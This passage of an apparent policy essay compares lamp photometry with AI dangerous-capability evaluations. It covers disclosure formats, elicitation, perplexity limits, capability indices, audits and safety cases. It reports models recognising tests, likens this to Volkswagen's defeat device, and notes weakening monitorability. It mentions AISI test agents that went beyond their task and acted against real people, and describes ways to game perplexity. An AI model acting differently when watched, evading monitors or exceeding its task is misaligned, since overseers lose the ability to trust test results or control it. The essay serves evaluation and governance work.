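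Insurance has limits here because AI catastrophes are so far hypothetical, while fires were common enough for insurers to learn which devices caused them. Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace direct evidence of quality when buyers can't check the product itself but can see whether it breaks. For instance, a developer could offer to pay customers if its model leaked their data. But Grossman's argument assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product's quality, and the chance of a successful cyberattack also depends on the attackers. Also, no company could pay for the worst disasters.

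Investors already get standard documents from public companies, including the audited annual financial statements that American law has required since 1934. An investor worried that an AI company could be sued or forced to withdraw a model might want comparable safety information too, though investors mainly care about harm that the company would have to pay for.

Repeated filing may be the most dependable source of gains. A developer incurs the switching cost s once but saves paperwork with every new model. If a common report saved 0.5 per release, a developer's total gain, starting from a g of 1, would exceed an s of 3 after five releases. A developer that also lost 2 from looking worse would need nine. Frontier developers release models often enough for this to matter within a few years, but only if the regulators accept the same report.

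### Box-ticking

A common format may encourage companies to fill in the form rather than make their models safer. Dranove and Jin discuss evidence of a similar problem in health care, where report cards encouraged doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improved their scores without improving their care. When the law requires firms to disclose only one of a product's several kinds of quality, they may invest in that one and neglect the rest.

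The risk for AI is greatest with shared tests. A developer that knew which questions would determine its published score could train the model to answer them, or spend less on dangers that the form left out. A single overall safety score would be particularly risky. Dranove and Jin cite a similar problem with average ratings for health plans, which may reward plans for preventive services that many patients use, even if those plans neglect the few who need cancer care. An AI company could raise its average by reducing common, minor failures while doing little to prevent a rare catastrophe.

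These are good arguments against freezing the tests or combining the results into one number, but they are weaker against common headings. Developers can already write vague documents that mention all the expected topics. A form with fields for the baseline, the test settings and any tests left out would make this harder. It would still need some free text for risks its designers had not anticipated.

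Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built, sensibly allows incomplete records. An evaluator who lacks some information can leave those fields empty and still produce a comparable record, which reduces the temptation to fill them with meaningless text. A regulator would need to be stricter about a few essential fields, or developers could leave the embarrassing ones empty.

### Large incumbents

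The other common objection is that a standard format would favour the largest companies. The model supports this. If one developer's format becomes the standard, that developer gains 1 while the one that has to switch loses 2. Switching is also harder for a small company, which has fewer staff and less revenue to cover the cost.

The revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws exempts start-ups from the main legal duties, but it doesn't protect them from customers who demand the same paperwork from every supplier. CSIS warns that duties on other companies in the AI supply chain could also fall disproportionately on small businesses. A neutral format would at least make large developers bear switching costs too, and software that filled in routine fields would reduce everyone's costs.

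A common format can also help a challenger. Dranove and Jin note that favourable reviews are especially useful to companies without a strong brand. They repeat the conventional view that good ratings in *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s. A little-known AI developer with excellent safeguards is in a similar position today, because few customers will read its long system card closely enough to notice them.

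Who gains from a common format depends on whether it remains a disclosure or becomes a licence. Economists have long debated whether licensing protects quality, keeps competitors out or does both. Disclosure doesn't directly affect who may enter the market. A small developer with a mediocre report can still sell its model to customers who accept the risk. If the developer needs a good report to release the model at all, the companies that wrote the format have much more power over their competitors.

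## What can be checked: a lamp test and an AI evaluation

Another laboratory can check a published lamp test fairly easily by repeating the measurement. Checking a published test of whether an AI model has a dangerous ability is much harder, because the testers have to make choices that no rule has settled.

### How a laboratory tests a lamp

Under the UN draft, a front marker lamp for a self-driving car must give at least 50 candelas by day. To test one, a technician clamps it in a goniometer, a mount that can turn it to exact angles, and runs it at a set voltage until its output settles. A light meter stands at a fixed distance in a dark room.

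The meter measures the light that reaches it, in lux. The technician multiplies this by the square of the distance in metres to get the lamp's intensity in candelas:

intensity = lux × distance²

Suppose the meter is 10 metres away and reads 0.4 lux. The intensity in that direction is 0.4 × 10², or 40 candelas. The lamp needed a reading of 0.5 lux to reach 50 candelas. The technician then turns the lamp to each other angle the rule lists and takes another reading.

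To test a lamp's colour, an instrument reduces its light to two numbers, x and y, which give its position on a standard map of colours. SAE J578, an engineering standard for the colour of vehicle lamps, defines an area of the map for each permitted colour. For amber, y must be at least 0.39, at least 0.79 − 0.67x, and no more than x − 0.12. A turn signal with x = 0.57 and y = 0.42 passes because its y is above both lower limits, 0.39 and about 0.41, and below the upper limit of 0.45.

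The 40-candela lamp falls a fifth short of the 50-candela minimum. A measurement error of 5 percent would put its true output between 38 and 42, so a second laboratory would fail it too. With the same margin of error, two good laboratories could disagree about whether a 49-candela lamp passes.

The minimum of 50 was still a choice. The UN draft's minimum at night is 10, so the same lamp, with its reading of 40, would be bright enough after dark. American rules for many signal lamps add up the readings from neighbouring angles and let one angle fall to 60 percent of its own minimum if the group's total is high enough. A reading of 40 against a minimum of 50 could pass under such a rule.

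But regulators make these choices and write them down before the test, so the laboratory only has to measure accurately. When NHTSA rewrote the American lamp standard in 2007, it did so partly to present each performance requirement together with its test procedure.

### The same steps for a dangerous ability

Suppose two competent teams test how well an AI model can break into computer systems. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model succeeds at 50 percent of the tasks. The numbers are invented, but real evaluators face these choices.

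The teams first choose the tasks. One might pick short puzzles with answers a computer can check, while the other picks long, open-ended problems that resemble a real attack, and this choice can change the result a great deal. METR rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long human testers take to finish them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models are still improving exponentially in some areas but are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A team that tested only coding would have described a much more capable model.

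METR estimates that some of its newer tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, so their difficulty is partly a guess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The number of tasks also affects how precise the score is. If the first team uses 20 tasks and the model solves 8, the score is 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. The team would need roughly 370 tasks to narrow that range to 5 percentage points either way. Long, realistic tasks are expensive to write, so few teams will have that many.

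Next, each team has to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. It can give the model more time, better tools or more attempts. Suppose the first team allows one attempt at each task and the second allows three, counting a task as solved if any attempt works. If every attempt has an independent 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is:

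1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

The second team therefore reports 78 percent for the same model. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Neither team has made a mistake, because a real attacker can often try many times, but sometimes the first failure alerts the victim.

A low score on an AI evaluation may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit what the model can do. Lamp tests don't have this problem, because a lamp at the right voltage gives its full light.

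Evaluators also choose the conditions of the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave AI agents internet access in a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it. Some of the agents went well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. These precautions were sensible, but scores from the stricter environment may not be comparable with scores from the old one.

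Scoring can go wrong even when a test has an answer key, because the key may contain errors. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, are faulty, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2 percent by 2025, leaving almost no room to tell better models apart. Open-ended tasks need a person or another model to grade them, and graders can apply different standards. One might give credit for finding a weakness in a system, while another might require a complete break-in.

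The teams then compare their scores with the threshold. At 40 percent the model needs no extra safeguards, and at 78 percent it clearly does. The threshold in this example is a number, but real ones are mostly written in words, so somebody also has to decide which score amounts to, say, meaningful help for a novice. A cautious team might choose 30 percent to allow for weak elicitation, and a less cautious one might choose 70.

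Finally, they have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose testers try 300 times to get past them and never succeed. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1 percent. At that rate, up to 1,000 of every 100,000 harmful requests might succeed. Even this estimate assumes that real attempts resemble the testers', but determined attackers change their approach after each failure. One team might accept a 1 percent risk because most attackers would need several successes in a row, and another might refuse because one success could be enough.

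Two laboratories testing a lamp can disagree about whether it passes only when the reading is close to the limit, but two teams running an AI evaluation could follow good practice at every step and still get results well above and well below the threshold.

### Tests that the product can recognise

Some AI models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card of November 2026 reports more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. If a model behaves differently in tests, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave for customers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects models to become still more aware of evaluations as they improve.

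Developers could rely less on tests if they could watch models closely in use. They often have a second AI system read an agent's actions and written reasoning, and block anything harmful. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers can't yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

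Cars have had this problem too. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

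The laboratories' instruments were working properly, but the software could recognise the test because the car was on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. That predictability also lets two laboratories get the same answer. Tests of AI models have the same conflict. If evaluators publish their tasks, others can repeat the test, but a developer can also train on the tasks and a model may recognise them. If evaluators keep changing the tasks, the test is harder to recognise, but its results are harder to compare.

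An ordinary lamp can't change its output when it is being tested because it has no way to detect the laboratory, but an adaptive headlamp has sensors and software, so in principle it could.

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. This worked because nitrogen oxides are the same substance on a motorway as in a laboratory, and the researchers could measure them without Volkswagen's help. The European Union later added a road test to its approval process. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is to study its behaviour in ordinary use. Usually only the developer has records of that use, and a dangerous ability may almost never appear in them.

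The two cases also differ in who is to blame. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so the threat of a large fine could have stopped them. An AI model might learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A fine would give the developer a reason to look for the problem, but the developer might not know how to remove it.

### Perplexity as a common unit

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a measure of general ability that developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

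log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", or "pretraining loss" when they measure it after the first and largest stage of training.

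OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects important new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

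Pachocki mainly wants to pace AI development. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This is closer to a lamp rule than anything in the current safety frameworks, because it combines a number with a consequence.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on loss would have drawbacks that a complete scheme would need to address.

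The most fixable problem with perplexity is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a sentence of 60 characters, so that the sum in the formula (before dividing by n) is 12 for both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 10 | 15 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity per token | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Log-perplexity per character | 0.2 | 0.2 |

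Model B looks much better per token only because it cuts the sentence into smaller pieces. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026) points out that this is a real difficulty because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the distortion. The companies would also need to test on the same text, and an outsider can't repeat OpenAI's measurement on its own private code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could produce a shared dataset fairly easily.

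A more serious problem is that perplexity, like loss, doesn't reflect what a model learns after the first stage of training, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions by rewarding good results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, though a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

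Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same applied to frontier developers, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* about laws that assume better models come from more pretraining, because progress was moving to other methods.

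Larsen and colleagues give a simple example of how a developer could game the measure. A very capable model could be trained never to produce the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice this trick, but a developer might find subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appeared.

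It would sometimes be unclear whether a developer was cheating, because it might have good technical reasons for changing how it divides text or for training a model on something other than predicting the next token. A lamp maker has no comparable technical reason for a reading of 40. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme, because others could correct its flaws over time.

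Perplexity would be a useful addition to a disclosure but a poor measure of danger. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* observes that researchers can predict how pretraining performance improves with scale much better than the abilities that follow from it. Perplexity is therefore more like a lamp's watts than its candelas. Wattage was once a fair guide to how much light a bulb gave, though not to where the light fell, and it became a worse one when LEDs produced more light from the same power. Reinforcement learning has similarly made perplexity a worse guide to what a model can do.

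### One scale for many benchmarks

The main alternative combines the results of many tests. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a single scale, using a method from school testing called item response theory. In its usual form, a model with ability C takes a benchmark with difficulty D, and its expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

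The number a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, one a unit better should score 73 percent, and one two units better 88 percent. Researchers fit all the abilities and difficulties together, so a model doesn't have to take every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic used this approach for its Claude Mythos Preview model, with both its own tests and public ones.

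Unlike perplexity, an index of this kind covers the finished model, including what reinforcement learning added. But it still depends on how the underlying tests were designed and run, including the number of attempts and any errors in the answer keys. The formula also determines the index's units, so going from 127 to 149 doesn't make a model 17 percent more capable, whereas a lamp with 17 percent more candelas sends out 17 percent more light in the measured direction. An index of general ability could also rise while a model's skill with weapons stayed the same, or the reverse.

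### What outside checks can verify

People often propose outside checks as the answer to these problems. A check can show that a company followed a process, that a number is right, or that a model is safe, but showing one of these does not guarantee the others.

A lamp test has the same limits as an AI evaluation. Photometry can show that a high-mounted brake light is bright enough, but not that it prevents crashes. NHTSA got its evidence of crash prevention from trials in taxis and telephone company cars, and from police records. With that evidence, regulators could rely on the brightness test for lamps of that kind.

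| Check | Did the company follow the process? | Is the number right? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card recording how a test was run | Partly, if the record is honest | Only if somebody repeats the test | No |
| Audit against the company's framework | Yes | Only if the auditor repeats the test | No |
| Testing by an outside organisation | Not by itself | Yes, for the tests it runs | No, though it can find dangers |
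| Safety case | Partly | Only if reviewers check the evidence | It argues so, and reviewers must judge |

Cards take the least work of these. A card listing the number of attempts would show why one team reported 40 percent and the other 78. The framework that Reuel and colleagues built for Evaluation Cards also covers a plan written before the test, a log of the run, and checks for leaked questions, gaming and test awareness. The cards themselves include only what published documents are likely to contain. For decisions such as a promise made before the run, the framework relies on linked records, such as a public register of test plans. A register would make it harder for a developer to run a test ten ways and publish only the most convenient result.

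Audits work well for checking whether a company did what it promised. For example, the annual audits that Illinois will require could reveal that a developer released a model before finishing its own tests. That is valuable, but a company can also follow a weak framework perfectly.

Outsiders can test a model more directly if the developer gives them enough access. METR had unusually extensive access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. That is better than publishing nothing, but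 readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it. More openness would not have settled everything, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain.

Accreditation could at least show that auditors and testers are competent. An accreditation body inspects a lamp laboratory's equipment, and laboratories can measure the same lamp to see whether their readings agree. To compare AI testers in a similar way, an organiser could train a model with a known, harmless ability that appears only under certain conditions, send it to every applicant and see who finds it. This would directly measure skill at elicitation, the step where competent teams can differ most.

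Accreditation also needs an agreed method. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements. Starting with shared practices seems reasonable while the methods are still changing, though developers can ignore any practice they dislike in the meantime.

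Only a safety case is meant to answer the third question. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good one connects the test scores to the safeguards and the remaining risk, and states its assumptions so that critics can challenge them. Pachocki wants developers to agree on norms for trying to find flaws in these arguments. But Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a limit on perplexity.

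An aviation accident gives some reason for caution about safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had the right kind of document, a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the organisations responsible for checking the document had accepted it.

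The value of a safety case therefore depends on the reviewer's ability to reject it. A lamp laboratory can reject a lamp by pointing to a reading of 40, even if the maker is powerful and its own staff are junior. A reviewer who rejects a safety case has to defend a judgement against people who know the model far better, often while the company is waiting to release it. The reviewer needs access to the evidence, enough time, and an income that doesn't depend on the developer's approval.
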